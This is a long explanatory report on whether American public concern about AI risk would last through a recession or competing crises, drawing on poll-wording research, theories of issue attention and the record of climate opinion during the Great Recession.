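# Will public concern about AI risk last through economic shocks and competing crises?

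## Concern, salience and attention: what is being forecast

Public concern about AI risk is the worry people report when pollsters ask them about the harms AI might do, from lost jobs to machines that humans can no longer control. That worry is now widespread in the United States, but it competes for attention with a war in Iran, high living costs and, until November 2026, a midterm election campaign. Advocates of AI safety laws count on public concern because legislators are more likely to pass rules that voters want. Anyone planning such laws therefore has reason to ask whether the concern would survive a recession or another crisis.

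Two polls from September 2026 show why it is hard to tell from polling whether public concern about AI risk will last. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults, 73% said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When Gallup asked Americans that month to name the country's most important problem, 1% gave an answer classed as "advancement of computers/technology", the closest category to AI in *Most Important Problem*, Gallup's running table of results. Both figures can be right because the polls asked different questions.

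### Four things that can move separately

Concern is how worried people say they are about a subject when asked about it directly in a survey. Salience is how high the subject ranks against others, usually measured by asking people to name the most important problem or issue. Attention is how much people, news media or legislators are looking at the subject. Policy support is the share of people polled who favour a stated rule or law.

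A hypothetical respondent shows how salience can change while concern and attention stay the same. Dana, a bookkeeper in Ohio, follows AI news closely. In September she tells a pollster that she is very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, that she favours independent safety standards for AI companies, and that AI is the country's top problem. In January her husband loses his job at a car-parts plant, and when the pollster calls again, she names jobs as the top problem. She is as concerned about AI as before, still wants the safety standards, and still reads the same AI newsletter. Only her answer to the top-problem question, which measures salience, has changed. A newspaper that reported only that question would wrongly say that people like Dana had stopped caring about AI.

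Other shocks could change Dana's attention or policy views without changing how frightened she is. If the newsletter's editor switches to covering a war, she will pay less attention to AI even if she is no calmer about it. If a senator she trusts argues that safety standards would eliminate jobs, she may turn against the standards and stay just as frightened.

### What each kind of question picks up

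Quinnipiac asked a direct question, naming the threat and offering four answers. In response, 38% said they were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Direct questions tend to produce high numbers because it is easy to say "concerned" and respondents don't have to weigh AI against other worries, such as rent. Quinnipiac also described the threat as something AI "could potentially" do, so a person who puts the chance at one in fifty can honestly say they are concerned. The 38% is a better guide to strong feeling than the combined share who are very or somewhat concerned. It is also the figure to watch in a crisis, because the combined share doesn't change when people move from "very" to "somewhat".

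Election pollsters often ask voters to rate how much each of several issues matters to their vote. Voters can rate many issues highly, and they do. Hartig (2026), in *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*, reported that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote, and that clear majorities in both parties said the same of the future of democracy. Ratings may also reflect how stirred up a voter is in general. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that Democrats placed greater importance than Republicans on most issues. The question format also affects answers. Pew Research Center (2019), describing a randomised experiment with 4,581 adults, noted that studies repeatedly find more people say yes to an item when asked about each one separately than when they tick items on a list. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care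 Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives an October result for AI on a broadly similar question, from a survey of 1,119 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC.

A stricter format makes people choose between issues. In July 2026 the news outlet Puck (2026) gave voters 16 issues and asked for a first and a second choice. This shows their priorities, but only among the issues listed. Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026) tracks 13 national problems but not AI, so it would miss even widespread concern about AI.

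Gallup's question is open, so people answer in their own words and Gallup's staff sort the replies into categories. Because the pollster suggests no answers, the question is a hard test of whether a subject is on people's minds. But people skip open questions more often than closed ones, as Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* explains. Some replies also fit more than one category. "Computers are taking all the jobs", for example, could plausibly go under technology or unemployment. Gallup lets people give several answers (the September column adds up to 133%), so AI's 1% is not the result of a one-answer rule.

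| How the pollster asks | Poll | AI | Economy or living costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question about one threat | Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 73% concerned | – |
| Issues that matter to your vote, no need to choose | AP-NORC, October 2026, in EconoTimes | 35% | 85% (economy) |
| Pick from 16 issues | Puck, July 2026 | 2% first choice, 4% first or second | 29% first choice, 45% first or second (cost of living) |
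| Open question | Gallup, September 2026 | 1% | 31% (any economic problem) |

Within a few months, pollsters could get a figure for public concern about AI anywhere between 1% and 73%, depending on the question format. Anyone who compares a direct question asked before a crisis with an open question asked during it will see a collapse in concern, even if concern has not changed.

The wording of the open question also affects which problems people name, as a set of experiments on climate change shows. In September 2009, when the American economy was in serious trouble, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, randomly gave 906 adults one of four wordings. When asked the traditional question, about the most important problem facing the country today, 1% named global warming or the environment and 49% named the economy or unemployment. The environment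 rose to 7% when the question was about the world today, and to 14% when it was about the world in the future. When the question asked for the most serious future problem facing the world "if nothing is done to stop it", the environment came first with 25% and the economy fell to 10%.

A telephone survey that November gave much the same result. Yeager and colleagues then tested 12 versions on 3,486 online respondents to find out which words affected the answers. Asking about the world instead of the country raised mentions of the environment by about 10 points, asking about the future instead of today raised them by 6, and the phrase about nothing being done raised them by 2. Swapping "important" for "serious" made no difference. Other studies found that changing the noun also had little effect. *Distinguishing Between Most Important Problems and Issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) found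 that British answers about the most important "problem" and the most important "issue" were strikingly similar. *Using A Split-ballot Survey to Explore the Robustness of the 'MIP' Question* (Min, Ghanem and Evatt, 2007) reported high correlations between such versions in an American state-wide survey.

Most people would see an AI catastrophe, like climate change, as a future threat to the whole world. Gallup asks about the country's problems today, so someone who expects an AI disaster in 2040 can honestly answer "inflation". Gallup's 1% therefore probably understates how much AI matters to people, though by how much is a guess. Yeager and colleagues do not regard the traditional question as flawed, and a legislator who faces voters within two years has good reason to care about today's problems. But their survey also found that, during an economic slump, 76% of Americans wanted the government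 to put a lot or a great deal of effort into the problems the world will face "if nothing is done".

Answers to open-ended questions also change quickly. In Gallup's series, the share naming any economic problem rose from 16% in July 2007 to 86% in February 2009. In spring 2026, the Iran war dominated such answers for several weeks before the economy returned to the top, according to Napolitan News Service's *In Their Own Words* (2026).

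Measures of policy support can also mislead, because support depends on the trade-off people are asked to accept. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed, but slower AI development is a remote drawback for most households. A recession would let opponents raise a more painful one, such as "even if it costs jobs". Support also depends on the rule. When the same poll offered four options on the pace of development, only 30% chose the toughest, a halt to powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety.

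Researchers can measure attention without a survey by counting news stories, online searches, social media posts or congressional hearings. These counts are available daily and do not depend on people's memory or politeness, but they combine everything on a subject. A story about a chip maker's share price and a story about an AI system that ignored its operators both count as AI coverage. During a stock-market crash, AI could dominate the news while coverage of its dangers nearly stopped. Pollsters sometimes ask people about their own attention instead. The communications firm Narrative Strategies (2026) found in June that 48% of registered voters had recently seen, read or heard "a lot" about AI, compared with 36% for health care costs. Yet health care places well above AI in every ranking of voters' priorities, so hearing a lot about a subject evidently does not make it a top priority.

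### The same people or different people

Most of these figures come from repeated cross-sections, surveys that ask the same question of a new sample each time. A panel survey goes back to the same people. In its guide to writing survey questions, Pew Research Center advises pollsters to keep the wording the same when they want to measure change. It also notes that panels lose some members and recruit others, so they only roughly follow the same people.

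The difference matters because a popular explanation for fading worry is that a new fear pushes out an old one. Suppose that 60 in every 100 people worry about AI and 40 worry about their income. A recession comes, and a year later the figures are 50 and 70. This could be displacement, if the ten who stopped worrying about AI are among the thirty who began to worry about money. But those ten may never have worried about money and simply got used to AI, while the thirty with new money troubles fear AI as much as ever. Repeated cross-sections would give the same figures in both cases, so only a panel could distinguish them.

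If a person's fear of AI falls in the same month that her fear of unemployment rises, a panel survey will record both changes, but something else, such as a change in the news she follows, may have caused them. To show that one worry reduced the other, researchers need an experiment that randomly assigns who hears about the recession.

Sampling error limits how small a change polls can detect. The October AP-NORC poll had a margin of error of plus or minus 3.9 points. For the change between two polls of that size, the margin is about 5.5 points (3.9 times the square root of two), so a four-point fall from one poll to the next could be due to chance alone.

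### Voters and politicians

A member of Congress can agree with the 86% and still give AI safety no time, because members spend their time on the issues they expect to decide elections. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staffers which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms. 93% included inflation and the cost of living, and 6% included AI and data centers. Staffers' guesses about voters are thus much closer to the answers to Gallup's open question than to the answers to Quinnipiac's direct one.

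A bill can fail even when public support for it hasn't changed, and a few committed members can push a bill through while hardly any voters are paying attention. Politicians' attention therefore has to be tracked through hearings, bills and votes, with public polls as only indirect evidence. Neither party has a clear advantage with voters on AI yet. In an April poll of registered voters by Fox News (2026), 51% said the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said the Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error.

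### Which worry about AI

"Worry about AI" covers at least two kinds of fear. General worries are about things like jobs, misinformation, children and electricity bills, where people can already see or imagine harm in their own town. Catastrophic worries are about humans losing control of AI, or someone using it to kill on a vast scale.

General worry seems to be growing. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (PBS News, 2026) reported that concern about the environmental effects of AI also rose over the year. Gallup's 27% and Quinnipiac's 73% don't show that Americans fear extinction more than losing their jobs, because Gallup asked workers about their own jobs,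 while Quinnipiac asked the general public about human extinction.

Worry about AI catastrophe covers different fears. When Quinnipiac asked which troubled people more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents harming it. Someone in the first group may want laws against misuse but have little interest in the rules researchers propose for keeping advanced systems under control.

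A crisis could easily push the two families of concern in opposite directions. Layoffs might make people more afraid for their jobs and less willing to listen to warnings about losing control of AI. A poll that asked only "how concerned are you about AI?" would then show no change, which would reassure advocates of safety rules even as their own issue lost ground.

### The forecast in measurable terms

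A forecast has to name the measure, the shock, the size of the change and how long it lasts. The autumn 2026 figures are the natural starting points. For concern, the forecast should estimate how many points the 73%, and the 38% inside it, would each lose compared with the last poll before the shock that used the same wording. For policy support, it should estimate whether the 86% would hold once opponents estimate how many jobs the standards would eliminate. Attention can lose most of its value within weeks, so the length of the dip matters more than its depth. Salience on Gallup's open question is at 1% and can barely fall, but a crisis could stop it from rising. On the rated list, AI is at 35% and has room to move in either direction.

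The effect on public concern also depends on the kind of shock. An ordinary recession or a war would compete with AI for people's attention. An AI crash, meaning a sharp and lasting fall in the value of AI companies and in investment in AI, would bring heavy news coverage of the technology, but might also persuade people that it was never as powerful as they had thought. If voters blamed a recession on AI, their worry about the economy would also be a worry about AI.

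## Theories of why worry fades: the finite pool of worry and the issue-attention cycle

A forecast also needs a reason to expect concern to fall. The best-known is that people can only worry about so much at once, so a frightening recession would leave less room for worry about AI. The public may also tire of a problem regardless of the economy. Newspapers and legislatures may have room for only some problems at a time, and voters may stop asking for a law once they have one. Researchers developed these ideas by studying other subjects, including Argentine harvests, American smog and the defence budget. The ideas differ on whether concern would return after the recession, which may matter more than how far it fell to anyone deciding when to propose a law.

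### The finite pool of worry

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. Elke Weber, a psychologist who studies decisions about risk, popularized the idea through her work on climate change. Writers usually trace it to experiments by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, although those experiments were about a different subject.

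In *Preferences for Separating or Combining Events* (1991), Linville and Fischer asked people whether they would prefer good and bad events to happen on the same day or some time apart. Prospect theory, the standard psychological account of how people value gains and losses, suggests they would prefer two losses on the same day, because each further loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of losing a sum is the square root of that sum. Losing $100 and $50 on separate occasions then causes 10 + 7.1 = 17.1 units of pain, while losing $150 at once causes 12.2. Participants instead tended to prefer spreading losses out, and gains too, but they liked a loss to arrive together with a gain that could soften it.

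Linville and Fischer proposed that people have limited physical, mental and social resources for coping with emotional events, and that these resources recover with time. Two bad events on the same day would therefore draw on the same resources, while a month between them would allow time for recovery.

The study doesn't directly support a claim about public opinion. Participants chose between imagined schedules of personal setbacks, not national threats, and nobody measured whether fear of one thing had reduced their fear of another. The model also includes recovery, which people who cite the finite pool of worry tend to leave out. If the reserve refills, worry about AI should return once the shock of a recession has passed.

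Even for personal setbacks, the idea that each bad event simply draws down a reserve does not fit all the evidence. Seta, Haire and Seta (2023), in *Choices and affective reactions to negative life events*, found in three experiments that people reacted more strongly to one very bad experience than to the same experience plus a milder one. If the reserve idea were the whole explanation, adding a bad event could not make people feel better. The participants seem to have partly averaged the two events, so the milder one weakened their overall reaction.

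James Hansen (an agricultural climate researcher, not the NASA scientist), Sabine Marx and Weber introduced worry itself into the research with their 2004 report, *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making*. The report dealt mainly with how farmers in the Argentine Pampas and south Florida use seasonal climate forecasts, but the researchers also asked Argentine farmers how much they worried about several risks, including climate and politics. When worry about one risk went up, worry about the other went down, even though the second risk had not decreased.

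This is much closer to the hypothesis, but it's still thin evidence for it. The climate risk was the next season's rain, which decides a farmer's income within months, and not global warming. Rating several risks side by side is also a problem, because a farmer who has just moved drought up the scale may move politics down only to show that drought now matters more. That would be a change in salience, with no change in how frightened the farmer is.

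Weber then applied the idea to climate change. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), she argued that people protect themselves when they feel worry, and that most people know global warming only from statistics, which rarely produce that feeling. She warned against relying on vivid, frightening images to produce it, partly because fear of warming might crowd out worry about other things that deserve it. She returned to the subject in a 2010 review, *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?* After the financial crisis, the hypothesis could now help explain why Americans seemed to worry less about the climate as they worried more about their jobs. Both papers drew on earlier studies and did not test the hypothesis directly. Later panel surveys and experiments did.

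The finite pool of worry hypothesis is hard to test partly because it doesn't include an estimate of the pool's size. Suppose Dana, the bookkeeper whose husband loses his job, can hold 10 units of worry. Before the layoff she has 3 units about AI and 4 about everything else. The layoff adds 5, for a total of 12, so 2 units have to go, but we can't tell from the hypothesis whether she will worry less about AI or about something else. If she had started with only 2 units about everything else, the new worry would have fit and her worry about AI would not have changed. The pool could therefore be real and still have little effect on average national concern about AI, because many people may be well below their limit. A small average effect would not refute the hypothesis, but it would make the hypothesis much less useful for forecasting.

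Weber's "worry" is also narrower than the concern that pollsters measure, because she meant a feeling that pushes people to act. A person can lose that feeling and still believe, and tell an interviewer, that AI is dangerous. If that is common, a recession could weaken AI safety campaigns while the share of people telling Quinnipiac they are concerned stayed near 73%.

### Downs's five stages

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs published "Up and Down with Ecology" in the magazine *The Public Interest*. He wanted to know how long Americans would stay interested in pollution, and he argued that public interest in most domestic problems follows the same course, which he called the issue-attention cycle. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post, reproduces much of the article. Downs gave five stages:

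1. Before the problem is public, a bad situation exists and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but most people pay no attention. Conditions are often worse at this point than later, as Downs thought was true of poverty and malnutrition.
2. A dramatic event, such as the city riots of 1965 to 1967, alarms the public. People are also euphoric, because they believe that society can solve the problem quickly.
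3. People gradually learn what a solution would cost. Downs's example was smog, which comes largely from cars that millions of people do not want to give up.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, others find the subject threatening and stop thinking about it, and others are simply bored. By now another problem has usually reached the second stage.
5. The problem goes into a long limbo, with occasional revivals of interest.

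In the issue-attention cycle, interest in a problem falls mainly because people learn how much they would have to give up to solve it and grow tired of the subject. A new crisis plays a smaller part, drawing their attention after interest has begun to fall. On this view, concern about AI could fade even in a booming economy. If it faded during a recession, observers would probably blame the recession for a decline that would have happened anyway.

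Downs thought only some problems went through the cycle, and that these usually had three characteristics. First, most people suffered much less from the problem than a minority did, usually less than 15% of the population, so daily life did not keep reminding the majority of it. Second, the arrangements that caused the suffering also benefited a majority or a powerful minority, who would resist change. Third, the problem was not exciting, or no longer was. Television showed riots every night while they lasted, and when they stopped, interest in the conditions behind them dropped sharply. Simonpoli (2023), in a student guide to Downs published by the London School of Economics, applies the same reasoning to racism in the United States after the murder of George Floyd in 2020, when protest spread across the world but most people's attention moved on within months.

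### Why Downs expected the environment to fade slowly

Downs thought that public interest in the environment was already about halfway through the cycle in 1972, but he expected it to decline more slowly than interest in poverty or race because pollution, especially smog, was easy to see and clearly threatening. He remarked that a deadly smog would, ironically, help the environmental cause. Pollution also threatened nearly everybody, so politicians could attack it without making many enemies, and they could blame a few rich and powerful companies. Downs added that technology could fix much of the damage without changing how people lived, that companies would profit from cleaning up, and that "the environment" was vague enough to cover many causes.

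Some of these reasons have held up better than others. The point about blame is still useful. Simonpoli contrasts climate change, where people can direct their anger at the fossil fuel industry, with racism, where most of society would have to change its own behaviour. But Downs was wrong to expect the environment to stay politically safe. According to *Public Opinion on the Environment*, an article from the research institute Resources for the Future, neither party had a clear advantage on the subject in the late 1960s and early 1970s. By Bill Clinton's presidency, Democrats led 45% to 17% in one poll. AI also started as a nonpartisan issue and could become partisan in the same way.

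The AI companies would make good villains in Downs's sense, though whether AI meets his other conditions is harder to judge.

Downs also argued, more hopefully, that any new agencies and programmes governments set up while interest is high almost always persist after the public has moved on. As a result, he argued, a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention, effort and concern afterwards than one the public has never discovered. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which ran much of President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty and was still open in 1972. Congress replaced it with a smaller agency in 1975, and that one closed in 1981. But other departments had taken over several of its programmes, including Head Start, the preschool scheme for poor children, which still exists.

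### What Americans thought after the peak

Environmental opinion in the 1970s and 1980s is the natural test of Downs's issue-attention cycle, since the environment was his own example. He was right about one measure and too pessimistic about others.

The salience of pollution fell quickly. The polling firm Harris regularly asked Americans to name the two or three biggest problems they wanted the president or Congress to address. Resources' *environment an enduring concern* reports that mentions of pollution dropped sharply after 1970. It suggests that answers to this question follow whatever dominates the news, where environmental subjects had not been prominent since 1972. In the same years, support for environmental spending and for paying higher prices to protect the environment held up.

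High inflation did not end that support either. In 1978 a researcher repeated several older poll questions that made people choose between a cleaner environment and lower prices. According to Resources' *environmental issues of the 1980s*, 62% chose to pay more to protect the environment, though policymakers and environmentalists in Washington had expected people to choose lower prices. The choice was hypothetical, so the result probably overstates people's willingness to pay. But the questions were worded as in earlier polls, so it is good evidence that support had not collapsed.

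Robert Cameron Mitchell, a sociologist who studied these polls, distinguished the salience of an issue, meaning people's immediate personal interest in it, from the strength of their opinion about it (National Academies, *Linking Science and Technology to Society's Environmental Goals*, 1996). Americans in the 1970s kept strong opinions about pollution even as their immediate interest in it declined.

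The 1980s are harder to explain with Downs's theory, because public support for environmental protection rose. *Environmental problems and protection* (Dunlap and Scarce, 1991) reviewed a wide range of national trends and concluded that the rise was substantial. One possible explanation is that older people who cared less had died and younger people who cared more had replaced them. *Surging Environmentalism* (Kanagy, Humphrey and Firebaugh, 1994) tested this with 8,311 responses from 1980 to 1990 to the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. Replacement accounted for part of the rise, but a larger part came from growing concern across all generations, including adults who had lived through the supposed boredom of the 1970s.

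Support later weakened again. Immerwahr (1999), reviewing opinion research for the organisation Public Agenda, found that concern had dropped because invisible, long-term problems such as global warming frustrated people, not because they had stopped caring. Discouragement is one of the reactions Downs described in his fourth stage. It calls for a different response from boredom, because discouraged people may come back if someone offers a plan that looks likely to work.

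### What governments do after the peak

Downs relied on his own impressions rather than systematic data. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for the cycle in the organisation of the American federal government. Peters and Hogwood used the government's official manual to code all 2,071 changes to federal bodies between March 1933 and July 1982 as initiations (a new body), successions (one body replacing another that did similar work) or terminations (a body closing with no replacement). They then counted these events by decade in 15 policy areas and a residual group.

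Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Defence peaked in the 1940s, welfare in the 1960s and energy in the 1970s. After the peak, activity dropped but usually stayed above its old level. Peters and Hogwood identified five areas with enough years on both sides of a peak to compare, and reported that activity in them was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

Policy areas vary a lot around this average. Defence and welfare fit Downs's claim well. Welfare had about nine events a decade before its peak and 25 in the period after it. Transport barely fits, with about 20 events in each of the three periods before its 1960s peak and 22 in the twelve and a half years after it. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s, is not among the five. It had 16 events in the seven years before 1940 and averaged about 16 a decade from the 1950s on. So government often, but not always,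 does more after a surge of activity than it did before.

Much of the later activity was succession, or replacement. In commerce, replacements made up 38% of events in the 1930s, when the New Deal was creating new agencies, and 76% in the 1940s. Peters and Hogwood explain that reformers find a problem easier to reopen once government has an agency for it, because they no longer have to argue that the subject is government's business. The agency also has staff and a budget to defend itself, and the people it serves have something to lose. An AI safety body created during a burst of public interest would have the same advantages, though its successor might have a quite different job.

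Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs did not make clear whether the public learns the cost of a solution before or after government acts. Costs often become plain only when officials try to carry out a law, and by then an agency exists to resist repeal. If opponents can publicise the costs before the law passes, the agency may never be created. This would be easier in a recession, because costs look larger then.

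Public opinion and government activity moved roughly together. Peters and Hogwood used 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981 that asked for the country's most important problem. For each of 12 policy areas, they compared the decade when public concern was highest with the decade when government organisations changed most. The two decades coincided in seven areas. Government activity peaked a decade later in four, including the environment, and earlier only in social welfare. Decades are too coarse to show cause, but the lag suggests that government may keep reorganising around an issue after the public has turned to something else.

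In the University of Kansas' *Political interest in environmental issues persisted despite economic recession* (2015), Robert Rohrschneider, a political scientist there, attributed the persistence of environmental politics partly to an existing infrastructure that keeps interest going when public attitudes shift. AI safety has much less of that infrastructure than the environmental movement had by 2008.

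### Competition for limited space

Sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk objected to the idea that problems pass through stages one at a time. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), they described many problems competing at once in "public arenas" such as newspapers, television, legislatures, courts and campaign groups. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity, such as the number of columns in a newspaper or hearing days for a congressional committee. Dramatic and novel problems tend to win space, and the harm a problem does only partly determines whether it succeeds.

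The arenas are linked, which can make attention rise or fall quickly. Reporters cover a hearing, other reporters follow them, and legislators call another hearing because of the coverage. When a war fills the front page, attention to the issue falls through the same links. Hilgartner and Bosk also recognized that individuals have limits, including how much "surplus compassion" they have left for causes outside their own lives, an idea similar to the finite pool of worry.

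Their model is a sociological counterpart to what researchers now call the finite pool of attention, the hypothesis that people have limited attention rather than limited worry. Under this hypothesis, a recession could remove AI safety from the news without making anyone less afraid of AI. Gallup's polling during the Second World War is an extreme case. Peters and Hogwood note that from 1942 to 1945 Gallup often asked about the most important problem "other than winning the war", presumably because the war would otherwise have dominated the answers. Americans still had other worries, and Gallup could find them by excluding the war.

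A problem can also fail to enter the competition for public attention. Nisbet (2006) applied these ideas to 25 years of coverage of plant biotechnology in the *New York Times* and *Washington Post*. Genetically modified crops caused far less controversy in the United States than in the rest of the world, although the technology was the same. Downs might have said that American interest never reached the second stage, while Hilgartner and Bosk would look for what kept the subject out of the public arenas.

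Downs observed that parts of an old problem may become attached to whatever problem now holds the public's attention. In this way, concern about AI could survive a rise in concern about jobs, if voters decided that AI had caused their layoffs.

### The public as a thermostat

Concern can also weaken because government has done something about it. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien set out this idea in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). A thermostat calls for heat when a room is colder than the chosen temperature and stops when the room warms up. Wlezien proposed that voters treat policy in a similar way, and wrote the relationship as

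R = P* − P

P* is the amount of a policy the public wants, P is the amount it is getting, and R is its demand for more, which is negative when people want less.

Suppose we could score the strictness of AI safety rules from 0 to 10, and the average voter wants a 7 while current rules are at 2. The demand for stricter rules, R, is then 7 − 2 = 5, which is strong. If Congress passes a law that raises the rules to 5, R falls to 7 − 5 = 2. A poll asking whether government should do more about AI would show that demand had more than halved, even though the average voter still wants a 7.

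A recession could produce the same reading without a new law. If voters fear that strict rules lead to job losses, P* might drop from 7 to 4. With the rules still at 2, R would again be 2. Advocates would see the fall after the law as a success and the fall in the recession as a defeat, even though the poll number is the same. If the law passes and the recession also hits, R = 4 − 5 = −1, and voters want Congress to loosen the new law.

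A pollster can tell these cases apart by asking whether people support a specific rule, as well as whether they want "more" done. Support for a rule already in force comes closer to measuring P*. Quinnipiac asked this type of question about independent safety standards, which 86% favoured. That support should last after a law passes, even if demand for further action falls. If support for the rule drops during a recession, the public has probably changed its mind.

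Wlezien tested the model on American opinion about spending, using surveys that ask whether government spends too much, too little or about the right amount. Support for more spending on defence, and on a group of social programmes, tended to fall after budgets rose. He couldn't observe P* directly, so he used stand-ins, such as Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union for defence. Budgets suit the model because P is measured in dollars, but there is no agreed way to measure how strict AI rules are. Voters who rarely think about AI may also not notice when the rules change.

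The model does help to explain the 1980s. Ronald Reagan's administration came into office in 1981 intending to loosen environmental regulation. If P falls while P* stays the same, R rises, which fits the rise in support for environmental protection that Dunlap and Scarce found. But the model can't explain that rise by a fall in P alone, since the decade also brought the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which may have raised P*.

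Weber described a similar pattern in individuals, which she called the single-action bias. People often stop after taking one step against a danger, even when further steps would help, because the first step relieved their worry. Congress might likewise stop after passing a modest AI law.

Negative feedback pushes a system back towards balance, as a thermostat does. Attention can also produce positive feedback, in which each burst of interest attracts more. *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* describes the two processes as alternating, with long quiet periods followed by short periods in which institutions are created or destroyed. Downs's cycle mostly describes what happens after a burst of attention, and none of these models predicts when the next one will come.

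### What each theory implies for a recession

All four accounts allow for AI staying near the bottom of Gallup's list in a recession, so that result would not help us choose between them. It would help to know whose concern falls, whether it comes back, and whether a law passed before it fell.

| Theory | Concern about AI | Salience of AI | Attention to AI | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
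| Finite pool of worry | Falls among people whose money worries grow and who are near their limit; recovers as those worries ease | Falls | Probably falls, as a side effect | People whose money worries grow most lose no more concern about AI than anyone else |
| Issue-attention cycle | Declines gradually once people see the cost of a solution, with or without a recession; stays above its level before discovery | Falls and stays low, with brief revivals | Falls, but agencies created earlier keep some of it going | Interest stays high for years after the costs are widely known, or drops back to where it began |
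| Competition for space (finite pool of attention) | Need not change | Falls while the recession dominates | Falls quickly, unless AI becomes part of the recession story | Coverage and hearings on AI risk hold steady while the recession crowds out other subjects |
| Thermostatic model | No direct prediction | No direct prediction | No direct prediction; demand for more rules falls if a law passes or if people come to want less regulation | After a strict and well-publicised law, demand for more rules does not fall although people want the same level as before |

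## National polls: climate concern in the Great Recession

Climate change is the best-documented case of what happens to public concern about a slow, global danger during a severe recession. In March 2007, 41% of Americans told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about global warming. By March 2011, only 25% did. In between, banks failed and unemployment more than doubled. But Congress also fought over a climate bill, Republican leaders turned against climate policy, and someone leaked thousands of climate scientists' emails. Researchers therefore still disagree about how much of the fall the economy caused.

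### What fell, and when

Gallup asks the same environmental questions every March. One measures concern by asking how much people worry about global warming. Another, the environment-or-growth question, measures priorities by having people choose between protecting the environment at some risk to the economy and pursuing growth at some harm to the environment.

| March | Worry "a great deal" about global warming (Gallup) | Put the environment ahead of growth (Gallup) | US unemployment rate |
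|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 41% | 55% | 4.4% |
| 2008 | 37% | 49% | 5.1% |
| 2009 | 34% | 42% | 8.7% |
| 2010 | 28% | 38% | 9.9% |
| 2011 | 25% | 36% | 9.0% |
| 2013 | 33% | 43% | 7.5% |
| 2014 | 34% | 50% | 6.7% |
| 2016 | 37% | 56% | 5.0% |
| 2017 | 45% | 56% | 4.4% |

Americans' concern about the economy rose much faster than their worry about climate change fell. The share naming an economic problem as the country's most important rose from 38% in January 2008 to 86% in February 2009. Over roughly the same period, the share strongly worried about global warming fell from 37% to 34%, a change small enough to be chance.

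Priorities shifted sooner. Between March 2008 and March 2009, the share of Gallup respondents who put the environment ahead of economic growth fell by seven points, and for the first time since Gallup introduced the question in the 1980s, more people chose growth. Pew found a bigger drop in the share who said protecting the environment should be a top priority for the president and Congress, from 56% in January 2008 to 41% a year later.

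Belief that the earth was warming also fell, which is harder to explain. The share of Americans who told Pew there was solid evidence of warming dropped from 71% in April 2008 to 57% in October 2009. Losing a job is an obvious reason to rank global warming below unemployment, but it is not evidence about whether the planet is getting hotter.

The fall in concern looks worse than it was because it followed a recent rise. Only 26% of Americans worried a great deal about climate change in 2004, according to Drexel University's *Study Predicts Public Opinion on Climate Change*, and concern fell back to about that level during the recession. Concern that has just risen quickly may be the easiest to lose, and much of the present worry about AI is recent.

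A dramatic event could still move opinion while unemployment was above 9%. In April 2010 an explosion on a BP oil rig began the largest marine oil spill in American history. By late May, 50% of Americans put the environment ahead of economic growth, up from 38% in March, but by the following March the figure had fallen to 36%.

Concern took much longer to recover than to fall. The environment regained its lead over economic growth as a public priority in 2014. Strong worry about global warming did not pass its 2007 level until 2017, eight years after the recession officially ended. Belief in warming recovered sooner, and by October 2012, 67% of respondents saw solid evidence of it.

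Concern also became more partisan as it recovered. According to Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who called climate change a major threat to the country rose from 40% in 2013 to 57% in 2019. It rose from 58% to 84% among Democrats, but only from 22% to 27% among Republicans. Gallup's figure jumped in 2017, just after Donald Trump took office promising to undo climate rules, which fits Wlezien's thermostat model. The recovery should not be credited entirely to falling unemployment.

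Concern about climate change fell in Europe over the same period. In spring 2008, 62% of respondents to the Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular survey, chose climate change from a list as one of the most serious problems facing the world. Early in 2009, 50% did, while the share choosing a global economic downturn roughly doubled. Some of that fall could be people changing their priorities, since they were choosing among problems. But the share who rated climate change a very serious problem when asked about it separately also fell, from about three-quarters in 2008 to under two-thirds by autumn 2009. The share choosing it from the list was still about 50% in 2013, when unemployment in much of southern Europe remained very high, and reached 60% in 2019.

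### The evidence that unemployment did it

National averages can't show whether the people hit hardest by the recession changed their minds most. Kahn and Kotchen (2011), in *Business cycle effects on concern about climate change*, came closer by comparing states. Unemployment rose above 13% in Nevada but stayed near 4% in North Dakota, while both states received the same national news at the same time. If interest in global warming drops further where unemployment rises further, national news can't be the whole explanation.

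Kahn and Kotchen found that when a state's unemployment rate rose, its residents searched Google less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment". The size of the effect varied with the state's political leaning. In national surveys, residents of states with rising unemployment were less likely to think that global warming was happening and less likely to support American policies against it. An earlier version of the paper, from 2010, also found that in California counties where unemployment rose, fewer survey respondents chose the environment as the most important policy issue.

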